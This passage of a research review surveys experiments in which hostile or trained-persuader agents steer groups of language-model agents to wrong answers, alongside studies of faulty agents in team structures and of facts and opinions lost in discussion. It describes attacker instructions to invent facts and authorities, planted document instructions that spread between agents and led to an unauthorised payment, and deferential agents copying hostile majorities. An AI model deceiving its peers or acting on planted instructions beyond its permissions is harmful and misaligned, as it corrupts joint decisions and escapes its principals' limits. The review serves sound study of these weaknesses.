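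### Tests on groups of language models

Earlier studies of such attacks compared the first round's answer with the last. Samira Abedini said in *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a release from the German science news service idw, that her team wanted to know what happens in between. Her example was an open network of agents from several providers, where one provider sets up its agent to steer joint decisions to its own advantage.

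The agents in her team's experiments discussed multiple-choice questions in ordinary language for ten rounds, and in each round every agent reported a probability for each of the five options. The researchers then fitted the equations, which the agents never saw, to these probabilities. They used six language models and 200 questions, half from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and half from ToolBench, where the agents had to choose the right software tool for a request. Each group had four, six or eight members, including one attacker that was given a random wrong answer and instructed to defend it as its own view.

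The equations matched the discussions closely. R², the share of the variation in the agents' beliefs that the equations account for, ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across the six language models and two tasks. The fit was loosest for the smallest model, Ministral-3-14B. To test whether the equations could predict later rounds, the researchers also fitted them to the discussion up to round seven and predicted rounds eight to ten. R² for these predictions was between 0.77 and 0.97.

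That is good evidence that averaging with attachment describes how these agents' beliefs move, but weaker evidence that the equations can forecast an attack, because the discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, which makes the last three fairly easy to predict. Forecasting the end of a discussion from the first answers alone would be a harder test. Experiments on larger populations have also found tipping points, where a slightly larger minority suddenly wins over the majority, and averaging can't produce these.

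The researchers measured the attacker's success on the questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. They counted how often an honest agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. The table shows the results for groups of six, averaged over both tasks and four sets of instructions to the honest agents.

| Language model | Attacker at the hub | Fully connected | Attacker at the edge |
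|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Average | 65% | 33% | 24% |

The order matches the theory's prediction for every model. Enlarging the groups from four to eight agents generally made attacks less successful, but didn't fully offset the hub's advantage. The averages are close to the worked example's 66%, 31% and 22% only by coincidence. Those percentages are the attacker's weight in a blended opinion, for an arbitrary choice of ψ, whereas the averages in the table are based on answers that flipped.

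The difference matters because a small shift in opinions can flip all the answers at once. Suppose the honest agents around a hostile hub all start certain of the right answer. At ψ = 0.49 they end up 51% confident in it and keep it, but at ψ = 0.51 they all switch. So small differences between models or prompts can make a large difference to an attack's success.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the attacker's position. An attacker at the edge of a Gemini group did better than an attacker at the hub of a MiniMax group. In one Gemini discussion, the agents had to choose a tool for sending a text message. All five honest agents began with the right one, SMS_v2. The attacker, at the edge, argued that this name was a trap and that the real messaging tool was petFood. The hub accepted this after one round and the other four honest agents after two, and none changed back in the remaining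 eight rounds.

These results don't isolate the effect of stubbornness, because the attacker's instructions also made it highly persuasive. They told it to convince 60% of its peers and to push harder whenever one of them disagreed. In the model's terms, the attacker was both stubborn and likely to attract more than an equal share of attention.

### The price of resistance

Honest agents can protect themselves by holding on to their first opinions, but this also preserves their disagreements with one another. In the model, two honest agents that read the same messages keep a fraction 1 − ψ of their original disagreement. The table shows the trade-off for seven agents with equal attention.

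| Peer pull ψ | Attacker's share at the hub | Fully connected | At the edge | Honest disagreement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 16% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 31% | 22% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 66% | 51% | 10% |

At ψ = 0.9 the group almost agrees, but an attacker controls half the outcome even from the edge. At ψ = 0.3 no position gives the attacker a majority share, but the honest agents have settled less than a third of their differences. They may still be able to vote, but a system that requires agreement could wait indefinitely.

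The experiments partly support this. Abedini and colleagues told some honest agents to be highly agreeable and others to be moderately agreeable, which meant changing their answers only when a peer exposed a real flaw in their reasoning. When the attacker was at the hub, highly agreeable GPT-OSS-120B agents switched from right to wrong answers 95% of the time, compared with 21% for moderately agreeable ones.

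In fully connected groups, however, the effect reversed for two of the six models. Highly agreeable GPT-5 mini agents gave in 2.5% of the time and moderately agreeable ones 15.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar pattern, at 4.5% and 14%. The equations can't explain this, because in them a higher peer pull always helps the attacker. The likely explanation is that the prompts instructed highly agreeable agents to move further when several peers agreed, and in a fully connected group with one attacker, the peers who agreed were mostly honest and right. Around a hostile hub, the honest agents couldn't see one another's answers, so the majority couldn't help.

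An honest agent that refuses to drop a wrong answer pulls the group as hard as an attacker with the same attachment and position, because the equations don't account for intent or accuracy. Abedini and colleagues warn that stubborn but less competent agents can skew the result. They recommend only moderate attachment, combined with a system that lowers the weight of agents whose past answers were poor.

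## Experiments with hostile agents in small panels and debates

A hostile agent can spoil a group's answer by adding its own wrong answer to those the group combines and by persuading honest agents to change theirs. The averaging equations combine both effects into one number, the attacker's share of the outcome. Experiments can separate the two effects by changing one feature of a panel at a time and checking whether the honest agents keep their original answers.

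### One lead agent and five peers

Ko and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology ran the most detailed experiments of this kind, using the lead agent and five peers described earlier. The lead agent hears each peer only once and can't question them. Honest peers answer as best they can and add a one-sentence reason. Hostile peers all defend the same wrong option, and their instructions let them invent facts and authorities. In the main experiment, all six agents run on the same model.

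The table gives the lead agent's accuracy, in percent, on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The figures are averages over 1,400 questions in 14 subjects.

| Model | No hostile peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 58.9 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.9 | 57.1 | 53.9 | 39.4 | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.6 | 46.7 | 45.2 | 31.3 | 18.2 | 10.0 |
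| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 | 46.8 | 44.3 | 38.6 | 28.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.6 | 41.5 | 37.2 | 23.1 | 10.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1 | 38.8 | 36.4 | 29.9 | 24.7 | 22.1 |

The first two hostile peers together lowered each model's accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The third, which gave the hostile peers a majority, lowered it by another 6 to 15 points. Accuracy kept falling as more were added. GPT-4o's accuracy fell more with the fourth hostile peer than with the third, so this model was not simply following the majority. Gemma 3 12B came closer to doing so. With five hostile peers, it got 0.5% of the questions right, far below the 10% expected from guessing, which means it was copying their answers.

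GPT-4o scored 55.9% when it answered alone. Consulting five honest peers raised its score by about 5 points. When two of the five were hostile, most of that gain disappeared, and when three were hostile, GPT-4o scored lower than it did alone.

For some combinations of model and task, it took fewer hostile peers to lower accuracy. In one yes-or-no test, the model had to judge whether a user's request called for an external software tool. Qwen2.5 14B answered 56% correctly with one hostile peer, 41% with two and 9% with three.

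Ko and colleagues found the same pattern when the lead agent was OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, and the hostile peers ran on GPT-4o. The questions came from BBQ, a test for social stereotypes built on very short stories about two people. The ambiguous version of a story doesn't indicate which person did what the question asks about, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The detailed version adds a fact that settles the question. When the number of hostile peers rose from two to three, o4-mini's accuracy on stories about race fell from 98.6% to 66.8% on the ambiguous versions and from 98.8% to 88.4% on the detailed ones.

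The lead agent may have deferred partly because it was following instructions. It was prompted to choose the correct answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and, in the main experiments, not to explain its choice. A lead agent instructed to solve the problem first and consult the others afterwards might defer less readily.

In a few separate runs, the researchers did ask for an explanation. In one story, a fight began outside a bar when a bartender refused to serve a man and the man threw a bottle at the bartender's head. Three of the five peers said nobody could tell who started the fight. The lead agent agreed, and its explanation began by citing what most of the responses suggested. An explanation written on request may not reflect what produced the answer, but this one fits the accuracy figures.

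### Conformity and the size of the majority

These tests are modeled on experiments from the 1950s in which the psychologist Solomon Asch had people answer simple questions after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which repeats the design with seven unanimous AI peers, reports that Asch's participants went along with the group on about 32% of the critical trials. In the table above, GPT-4o lost well over half of its correct answers when all five peers opposed it. The two figures are not really comparable, because Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves, while many MMLU-Pro questions are hard enough that an unsure agent has good reason to listen to its peers.

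*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model tested. The models moved readily towards an answer close to their own, but hardly at all towards one far from it. Ten peers seldom swayed a model much more than five did, and in many cases they swayed it less.

The experiments varied different things, which may explain why this result differs from the steady decline in the table. Ko and colleagues kept the panel at five, so each added hostile agent replaced an honest one. Both results make sense if models respond more to the balance of opinion than to the number of speakers. In that case, an attacker who already has a one-sided panel gains little from adding agents, and a single honest dissenter may make a large difference. In the table, one honest peer among four hostile ones raised Gemma 3 12B from 0.5% to 10.7%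 and GPT-4o from 25.2% to 35.6%.

### More capable, longer and more polished arguments

Ko and colleagues then kept the number of hostile peers fixed and varied the model behind them. More capable peers did more harm. A lead agent on Qwen2.5 7B got 29.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions right against three hostile peers on the same model, and 22.6% against three on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. A 14B lead agent scored 31.3% against three hostile peers of its own size and 37.4% against three smaller ones. With only one hostile peer, changing its model shifted the score by about one point.

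The researchers suggest that hostile peers from the lead agent's own model family are especially persuasive, since Qwen2.5 14B often did more damage to Qwen lead agents than the generally stronger GPT-4o. The evidence is mixed, because Gemma 3 12B, from a different developer, brought the 7B Qwen lead agent down to 22.2%, slightly lower than Qwen2.5 14B did.

In the test of argument length, one hostile peer faced four honest peers that each wrote a single sentence. The hostile argument grew in steps from one sentence to three paragraphs, or from roughly 55 words to 250 on the detailed BBQ stories with Qwen2.5 14B. On those stories, the 14B lead agent's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% when the topic was gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% when it was race. A second hostile peer with a one-sentence argument would have lowered its accuracy by 16 to 18 points, so the extra text had more than half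 the effect of an extra hostile peer. The longer argument lowered the 7B lead agent's accuracy by only 3 or 4 points, but on three of the four kinds of story a second hostile peer lowered it by about the same amount.

Length mattered much less elsewhere. On MMLU-Pro, lengthening the arguments from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered each model's score by less than 2 points, and on ambiguous stories it hardly affected the 14B lead agent. Length mattered more on detailed stories even though they contain the answer, possibly because a long argument can raise doubts about a stated fact, whereas on an ambiguous story the lead agent only has to notice that the facts are missing. In one detailed story, a man had just started getting counselling at a crisis centre and a woman there was an experienced therapist. Asked who provided counselling, several peers gave the right answer in a sentence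 each. A single hostile peer argued over five sentences that the answer wasn't in the story, and the lead agent sided with it.

These results can't show that length itself influences models, because three paragraphs have room for more reasons than one sentence, and some of those reasons may be better. The experiment also covered only the two Qwen models.

Style of argument had the least consistent effect. Three hostile peers presented themselves as credible experts, argued formally and logically, or appealed to emotion. None of these styles did further harm to the 7B lead agent, and in places its accuracy rose slightly. The 14B lead agent was harder to move in some respects but more sensitive to style. Claims of expertise and logical argument lowered its scores in every group of MMLU-Pro subjects. All three styles lowered its scores on ambiguous stories, by up to 7 points, but had no effect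 on detailed ones.

### Several rounds and a vote

A hostile agent in a debate can try to persuade the others more than once, and it usually has a vote too. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most later work starts from. Three copies of a model debated each question for three rounds and then took a majority vote. One of the three argued throughout for a wrong answer. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. Across five models, the hostile agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%.

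A hostile agent can cause a drop of that size with little persuasion, because it holds one of only three votes. If the agents are independent and each right 70% of the time, as in the earlier voting examples, making one of them hostile cuts the chance of a correct majority from 78% to 49%, even if the other two never change their answers. The loss from the vote alone is smaller when the agents are copies of one model, because they share many of their errors.

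The change between the first round and the last is a better measure of persuasion, since the hostile vote is present in both. Groups running on GPT-3.5 lost between 20 and 30 points from first round to last, and the honest agents increasingly agreed with the hostile one. Groups running on GPT-4o lost up to 6 points on two of the tests and gained up to 9 on the other two, and the honest agents' agreement with the hostile one fell on all four. The harm to the GPT-4o groups therefore came mainly from the hostile agent holding one of the three votes.

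Longer debates did not help the weaker groups. When Amayuelas and colleagues extended some debates to nine rounds, agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger panels, with up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell by about the same proportion from round to round.

In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack corrupted a panel's final answer and how often it changed honest agents' minds, and found that almost none of the damage came from persuasion. They put three colluding agents in a panel of five, with GPT-4o as the default model. After the debate, a coordinating agent, also a language model, read everyone's final response and wrote the answer. The attack turned the final answer from right to wrong on 28.3% of the questions that the panel would otherwise have answered correctly. Only 3.26% of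 the honest agents that began with the right answer gave it up.

In a strict majority vote, three colluding agents out of five would win every time. The coordinating agent did better because it could weigh the arguments, but it still deferred to the hostile majority on more than a quarter of the questions. GPT-4o, as the lead agent in the earlier table, on balance lost about a fifth of its correct answers when three of its five peers were hostile. In both cases the result would suffer even if the honest agents held firm, because the weak point is the agent that reads the responses at the end.

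Liu and colleagues also planted misleading text in documents that the agents consulted. Debate cut the attack's success rate in producing wrong answers to 74% of the rate against a single agent. But when agents could open and change files, debate often made unauthorised actions more common, since an instruction picked up by one agent can spread to the others. In one task, where the agents had permission only to update an address, a planted instruction to read another file led to an unauthorised payment. This did not happen when a single agent faced the same attack.

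### An insider trained to persuade

The hostile agents described so far were all ordinary models with hostile instructions. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested one trained to persuade, and the results look very different.

Each of their debates had three honest agents, running the model Qwen3.5-9B, and one insider. The agents debated each of 400 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole set three times. The honest agents ended with the right answer 68.9% of the time without an attack and 25.4% of the time with the trained insider. The scoring left out the insider's own answer, so the entire 43.5-point drop came from honest agents adopting or keeping wrong answers. The insider's model had fewer than half as many parameters as the honest agents' model.

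With the same goal but no training, the same small model lowered accuracy to 61.0%, a loss of 8 points. A single hostile peer in the one-hearing experiments caused a loss of less than 2 points on the same set of questions. Three rounds, a smaller panel and a different model could each explain part of that gap. Most of the damage, though, appeared only with the training. Tests with ordinary prompted opponents are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, and a panel that withstands one or two such opponents may not withstand a trained one.

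The effect extended beyond the questions used in training. On four other sets of questions, covering misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic and medicine, the insider removed 60% to 70% of the honest agents' correct answers. On medical licensing questions, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 33.7%. Training the honest agents to resist the insider nearly eliminated the loss.

Two features of the design favoured the insider. One of the three honest agents had instructions to be suggestible, and each agent gave only a short argument before its answer, which left little room to rework a hard problem. Neither feature can explain the whole effect, because the debates with the untrained opponent also had both.

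An earlier experiment suggested that training gives an attacker a much smaller advantage. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three honest GPT-4o agents started at random points on a line and tried to gather at one of those points within ten rounds. They succeeded in 95% of runs without an attacker, 86% with a prompted insider and 83% with a trained one. The trained insider had learned which position to take, but its messages came from a fixed template, so it had little scope to argue.

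Results also varied a lot between settings. With two stubborn honest agents and one neutral one, the group agreed in 82% of runs without an attacker and in 96% with the trained insider. Each setting had only 50 runs, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The task also has no right answer, so an insider can delay agreement on a meeting point without convincing anyone of anything false. The experiment therefore tests disruption more than persuasion.

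### Chains, flat teams and hierarchies

Many teams of agents divide a job instead of debating one question, and in these teams a faulty member's position matters. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025, first published in 2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six existing systems of three kinds. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, as from an analyst to a programmer to a tester. In a flat team, the agents discuss the work and none is in charge. In a hierarchy, several agents work on the problem and one above them evaluates the results.

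The researchers made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The teams used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on programming, arithmetic trick questions, translation and grading other models' answers. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in chains.

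Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several attempts at the same task and can discard a bad one. A chain has only one programmer, so the next agent must repair faulty work or pass it on. The three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both kinds of fault. The sizes of the losses are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives larger figures for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, and does not explain the difference.

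The teams compared also differed in more than structure. Each structure had only two example teams, with different roles and numbers of agents. Faults hurt programming most, with an average loss of 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation. One of the two chains and one of the two flat teams worked only on programming, while both hierarchies worked on all four tasks, so some of the hierarchies' apparent strength may come from their easier mix of tasks.

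In addition, the researchers made only workers faulty in the hierarchies, never the agent at the top. When they put the fault higher up in two of the other systems, the damage grew. MetaGPT, a chain of agents modelled on a software company, solved 26.8% of the programming problems with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager, who hands out the work. Abedini and colleagues likewise found that a hostile hub does far more harm than a hostile agent at the edge. A hierarchy protects against bad workers by concentrating trust in the top agent, so its safety depends on that agent being sound.

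Inserted errors occasionally improved the result, raising one debating team's score on the grading task by as much as 12.1%. In a programming example, an agent noticed an obvious planted mistake and asked its partner to fix it. The partner also corrected an older bug that neither had mentioned. Subtle errors did not prompt this kind of review. In another example, an agent spotted a bug when the code had no comments, but accepted the same bug when a comment beside it marked it as corrected.

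### Questions that agents can check

An agent that can work out the answer itself should be harder to mislead. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* tested this with competition mathematics in debates among three agents, one of them hostile. It measured how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on questions that both had answered correctly at the start.

For honest agents on Llama-3.1-70B, this happened on 13.6% of such questions without an attacker and on 30.8% with one. The attacker made almost no difference for GPT-4.1, where the figure rose from 8.7% to 9.1%. But GPT-4.1 was still vulnerable on at least one checkable subject, university-level science, where its losses rose from 0.4% to 7.3%.

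The makeup of the panel also made a difference. When an honest agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, replaced one of the two honest Llama agents, the share of questions spoiled under attack fell from 30.8% to 6.1%. The drop may not be due to mixing models, because the second figure also counts the gpt-oss-120b agent's own answers, and that agent was probably better at math. A panel of three different but equally able models would be a cleaner test.

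Checkable questions protect a group when some agent has the ability, time and instructions to check the answer before deferring to others. In the comparison of team structures, programming suffered most from faulty members, even though anyone can run a program to see whether it works. A small mistake is enough to break a program, and in several of the teams nobody ran the code. In the BBQ experiments, the lead agent had the decisive fact and still followed a hostile majority much of the time.

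### What carries over to newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen2.5 family. Current models make fewer mistakes on the same questions, and a lead agent that knows the answer has less reason to rely on its peers. The exact losses in the earlier table are therefore not reliable forecasts for a panel built today.

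Greater ability has helped honest agents in several of these tests. GPT-4o resisted persuasion where GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-4.1 resisted it on mathematics where Llama did not. But the advantage shrinks when the hostile agents are also more capable, as when Ko and colleagues used stronger models for the hostile peers. The threshold also stayed at three hostile peers when o4-mini replaced ordinary models, at least on ambiguous questions.

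There are few results on the newest models. The trained insider's target, Qwen3.5-9B, came out in 2026 but is small, and Ju and colleagues did not test the insider in debates against any leading commercial model. The largest gap in this evidence is how one of those models would fare against a trained persuader. Recent models are not necessarily resistant, since GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash differed widely in tests by Abedini and colleagues.

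How well a model resists hostile agents also depends on how the agents are arranged. Gemma 3 12B was the most deferential of the six lead agents that Ko and colleagues tested, and it almost always copied a unanimous panel. But when Ju and colleagues set their trained insider against groups of agents trying to agree on a position, the same model was the hardest to disrupt. Its groups still agreed in 75% of runs, while groups using the larger Qwen2.5-32B agreed in 21%. A model that has passed one of these tests would still need testing in the arrangement where it will be used.

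## Experiments on how discussion narrows facts and opinions

A discussion may lose facts and opinions even without a hostile agent, so an experimenter who compares only its start and end would wrongly attribute the whole loss to the attacker. To measure the attacker's effect, the experimenter needs to compare the discussion with one among honest agents. Measuring the effect of the honest discussion also requires knowing how the same agents would have changed if they had never talked.

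Narrowing can therefore have three causes. Agents that share a model may drift towards the same position without any contact. Reading one another's messages may then bring their positions closer. A hostile member may crowd out more facts and opinions, or replace them with false claims.

### Opinions with and without discussion

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran every group twice, once with discussion and once without. In each run, 25 agents considered one contested question for ten rounds, about abortion, immigration, the environment versus economic growth, or whether politics should move left. All 25 ran on the same small open model, from the Llama, Mistral or Qwen family. Each agent played a person with a job, such as a nurse or a shop owner, and started with an assigned opinion. Twelve started on each side and one in the middle.

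In each round, every agent wrote two or three sentences of reasoning. From the second round on, it first read its own last message and those of its neighbours in the network. A separate model placed each message on a seven-step scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The model's rating matched a human reader's for 62% of a sample of 1,473 messages and was within one step for 93%.

In the solitary control, the same agents started from the same first messages, but each agent then saw only its own earlier text. The discussion and the control therefore began with the same spread of opinion.

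The groups ended less varied than the solitary agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, but the solitary agents also lost 44% of their variance on average. The groups lost 86% when every agent read every other agent, 82% when the agents formed two loosely linked communities, and 70% in a "small-world" network, where each agent read about six others, mostly close by. The average loss across the three networks was 79%, so more than half of it would have occurred without discussion.

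Without the control, discussion would seem responsible for the full 79%, and a designer might change the network to fix a problem that lies in the model or its instructions. The control also accounts for effects of the procedure. Only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their opinion, so some variance may have disappeared because later prompts dropped that instruction. This would explain why the solitary agents' variance fell sharply between the first and second rounds and then barely moved. The groups' variance kept falling under the same prompts.

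Discussion also made opinions more extreme. The average distance from neutral fell from 0.70 to 0.60 among solitary agents but rose to 0.78 in the groups. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side. In 21 of those, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. Simple averaging can't produce this, because opinions that start out balanced would average out near neutral. Something must push opinions in one direction, such as a leaning in the model that grows as agents repeat one another's arguments.

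The choice of network mattered less than these losses suggest. Only the difference between the fully connected and small-world networks was statistically clear, and it disappeared when the researchers used the agents' declared opinions instead of the scorer's readings. The main result didn't depend on the scorer, since the declared opinions also showed extra narrowing in 98 of 108 comparisons. Three prompting strategies slowed the loss but did not prevent it.

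The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions had no correct answers, so the narrowing was not in itself a mistake. The prompts told 13 of the 25 agents to favour information that supported their existing beliefs. Every run included this instruction, so its effect is unknown.

### Agents that start close together

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) found that discussion slightly widened the spread of opinion. The study covered 1,980 runs, each with five agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The agents ran on larger models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They rated a list of arguments and ranked policies, discussed the topic for two rounds, and then answered the same survey again. In a third of the runs, they took the survey twice without any discussion.

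The human assemblies started with an average distance of 18.8 between members' survey answers, and discussion reduced it to 17.6. The AI groups started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human figure, so there was little diversity for discussion to reduce. They ended at 6.8 or 6.9, depending on their instructions.

This may explain most of the conflict with the result from Fadel and colleagues. They assigned their agents opinions at opposite ends of a scale, far from the model's default. Flechtner's agents had no assigned opinions and probably began close to that default. In a 60-run pilot, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on real people's survey answers, which raised the starting distance from 7.5 to 27.7. Discussion then did bring the agents closer together on the arguments, though not on the policies.

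Groups that mixed models from different developers started at about 9.5, which is wider than the single-model groups but only half the human figure. Much of the narrowness is present before discussion begins, so changing the rules of discussion can't remove it.

### Facts that drop out

Opinions can converge for good reasons, such as everyone having heard a decisive fact. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked each fact through the discussion to see whether it was lost. They used 1,044 news stories and 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit on which human readers had disagreed.

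The model GPT-5 first broke each case into short factual statements, about 12 for a dilemma and 16 for a news story. It marked about eight per case as critical, meaning leaving one out could change how someone judged the question. It then divided the facts into four overlapping, incomplete sets that together covered the whole case.

Each agent received one set of facts and an assigned answer, yes or no. It wrote a post that used all its facts, then revised the post in three rounds after reading other agents' posts. Its instructions were to keep its facts and details as far as possible. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts still appeared in at least one agent's latest post.

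In one dilemma, a writer had paid for a holiday with a boyfriend whose passport had expired, and planned to stop reminding him to renew it. One agent's opening post contained six facts, including the date the passport had expired and the couple's arguments about it. Two rounds later, its post contained three facts, one of them from another agent. The rest was general talk about support, boundaries and accountability.

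The table gives the share of critical facts that remained anywhere in the group after three rounds. The ranges cover fully connected, tree and chain networks.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35–47% | 27–32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77–78% | 62–65% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 77–78% | 70–72% |

At worst, the groups lost just over 72% of the critical facts. GPT-4.1 lost far more than the other two models, perhaps because it writes more tersely. When the researchers asked each model what a news article was about, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

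Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 agents revise their posts without reading anyone else's. On news stories, these agents lost 19% of the critical facts over three rounds, compared with 68% in a fully connected discussion. Most of the loss in the discussion therefore came from exchanging posts. A likely reason is that an agent that must answer its peers in a single paragraph has less space for its own evidence.

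The opening posts contained nearly all of the facts that were later lost, so the loss matters when agents or a final judge see only the latest round. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining across the whole group by the third round would give a misleading picture in 65% of the dilemmas and 58% of the news stories. These percentages rest on GPT-5's judgment alone, and GPT-5 had also chosen the critical facts. Human annotators agreed with those choices about 77% of the time.

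Agents instructed to be stubborn kept a wider range of opinions than the others, but they lost facts almost as fast. A monitor that tracked only disagreement would therefore miss most of the loss of facts.

A mixture of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 60% of the critical facts from news stories, while a mixture of three GPT versions kept 36%. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that mixing models slows the loss, but most of the advantage could come from including Gemini and Qwen, which keep more facts than GPT-4.1. Groups running only on Gemini or only on Qwen kept more than the three-developer mixture, and fully connected groups running on just one of its three models kept about 56% on average.

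### A false story among honest agents

The same researchers then put one malicious agent into fully connected GPT-4.1 groups discussing the news stories. GPT-5 wrote a plausible false claim about each story, which the malicious agent received as its evidence, along with a stance opposite to everyone else's. The honest agents received only true facts. When GPT-4.1 was given the whole article, it identified all of these claims as false.

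37% of the honest agents repeated the false claim in their final posts, and 59% of the groups' final outputs contained it. A claim that entered the discussion early was gone by the end in only 13% of cases. Together, the honest agents had the evidence to reject the false claim, but each had only part of that evidence, and those parts were dropping out of the discussion.

When groups discussed news stories, the share of critical facts that survived also fell, from 32% without an attacker to 19% with one in the same kind of group, a loss of about 13 points. Wan and colleagues report a larger gap because they compare the 19% with 46.5%, which is their result for groups without an attacker discussing moral dilemmas. That comparison would make the loss 27 points.

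The malicious agent did damage mainly by adding false claims rather than removing true facts. The researchers argue that this was easier because fewer facts remained in the discussion. That is plausible, but no version of the test kept the true facts in view, so they can't show that doing so would have made the false claims fail.

### Variety in ideas

A group that is looking for ideas needs variety more than agreement. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 topics in machine learning. Each session ended with one proposal, and the researchers ran 50 sessions per topic for every type of group. They measured variety with the Vendi score:

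Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the proposals, divided by the number of proposals. The score ranges from 1, if all 50 proposals are identical, to 50, if they have nothing in common. When expert readers compared two sets of proposals, the set they found more varied had the higher score 87% of the time. Typical scores were between 2 and 3.5, so 50 sessions produced the equivalent of about three distinct ideas.

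Larger groups helped little. Going from three agents to seven raised the average score from 3.09 to 3.32.

A leader may narrow the search without intending harm. In some groups, one agent played a senior expert who directed the other two. When the topic was neuroscience, for example, the leader asked for applications and limits of brain imaging, and the final proposal combined brain imaging with the other terms in the leader's opening. The other agents opened their turns with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of the leader-led sessions, and fewer than 1% of those sessions contained open disagreement.

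On individual topics, leader-led groups scored 2.29 for variety and groups of equals scored 3.09. When the researchers pooled the proposals from all topics, leader-led groups scored higher, at 6.9 compared with 5.6. The transcripts clearly show deference, but its effect on variety depends on whether variety is measured within each topic or across all of them.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that dense communication makes groups converge too early, though their evidence is mixed. They compared groups in which everyone always saw the whole conversation with groups that began by writing privately, a method human facilitators use to protect independent ideas. Private writing produced more variety at the start of a session. But groups of senior researchers ended with more varied proposals under full visibility (3.13 against 2.67), and this held on all 20 topics. Groups of first-year students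 showed almost no difference. GPT-5.1 also did better with full visibility (2.82 against 2.53).

The two measurements cover different things. Private writing can produce three different ideas within one session, but the group must still merge them into one proposal, and separate groups may end up with similar proposals. In that case, private first drafts would protect variety only if someone kept them.

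Mixing models had a clearer effect. Groups of student agents that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40, while student groups running only on DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.76. The mixed groups scored higher on 19 of the 20 topics.

### Biased verdicts without an attacker

Narrowing does the most harm when one agent makes the final decision from the discussion. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in three simulated workplaces. They are not the team that compared chains and hierarchies. No agent was told to sabotage the result, although some had poor evidence or biased instructions.

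In a newsroom, seven agents searched popular outlets quickly and three checked specialist sources. After five rounds, a summary agent decided whether a story was true. The story was always false, but the summary agent accepted it in six of ten runs.

The researchers suggest that the summary agent was following the majority. Their counts make this doubtful, because in four of those six runs more agents had called the story fake than true. In another run, most agents called the story true, but the summary agent rejected it. The summary agent may have given more weight to well-known sources and high view counts, which the researchers had attached to the false story.

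A second test supports the majority explanation better. A moderator had to choose a remedy for a faulty phone. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor, while engineers had found the real cause, a software bug. The moderator chose the wrong remedy in six of eight runs with seven analysts and three engineers, and in one of eight when the numbers were reversed. But reversing the numbers also added engineers with correct evidence, so the moderator may have been responding to better arguments as well as to the majority.

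The clearest result came from a chain of five agents planning a patient's treatment. The second agent recommended the correct plan from medical guidelines. The third played a senior doctor with strong biases and recommended a worse plan. The last two agents, an auditor and a summariser, chose the correct plan in all ten runs when their instructions said nothing about the doctor's standing. They chose the worse plan in all ten runs when the instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, even though those instructions also warned that authorities can be wrong.

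### How much each cause adds

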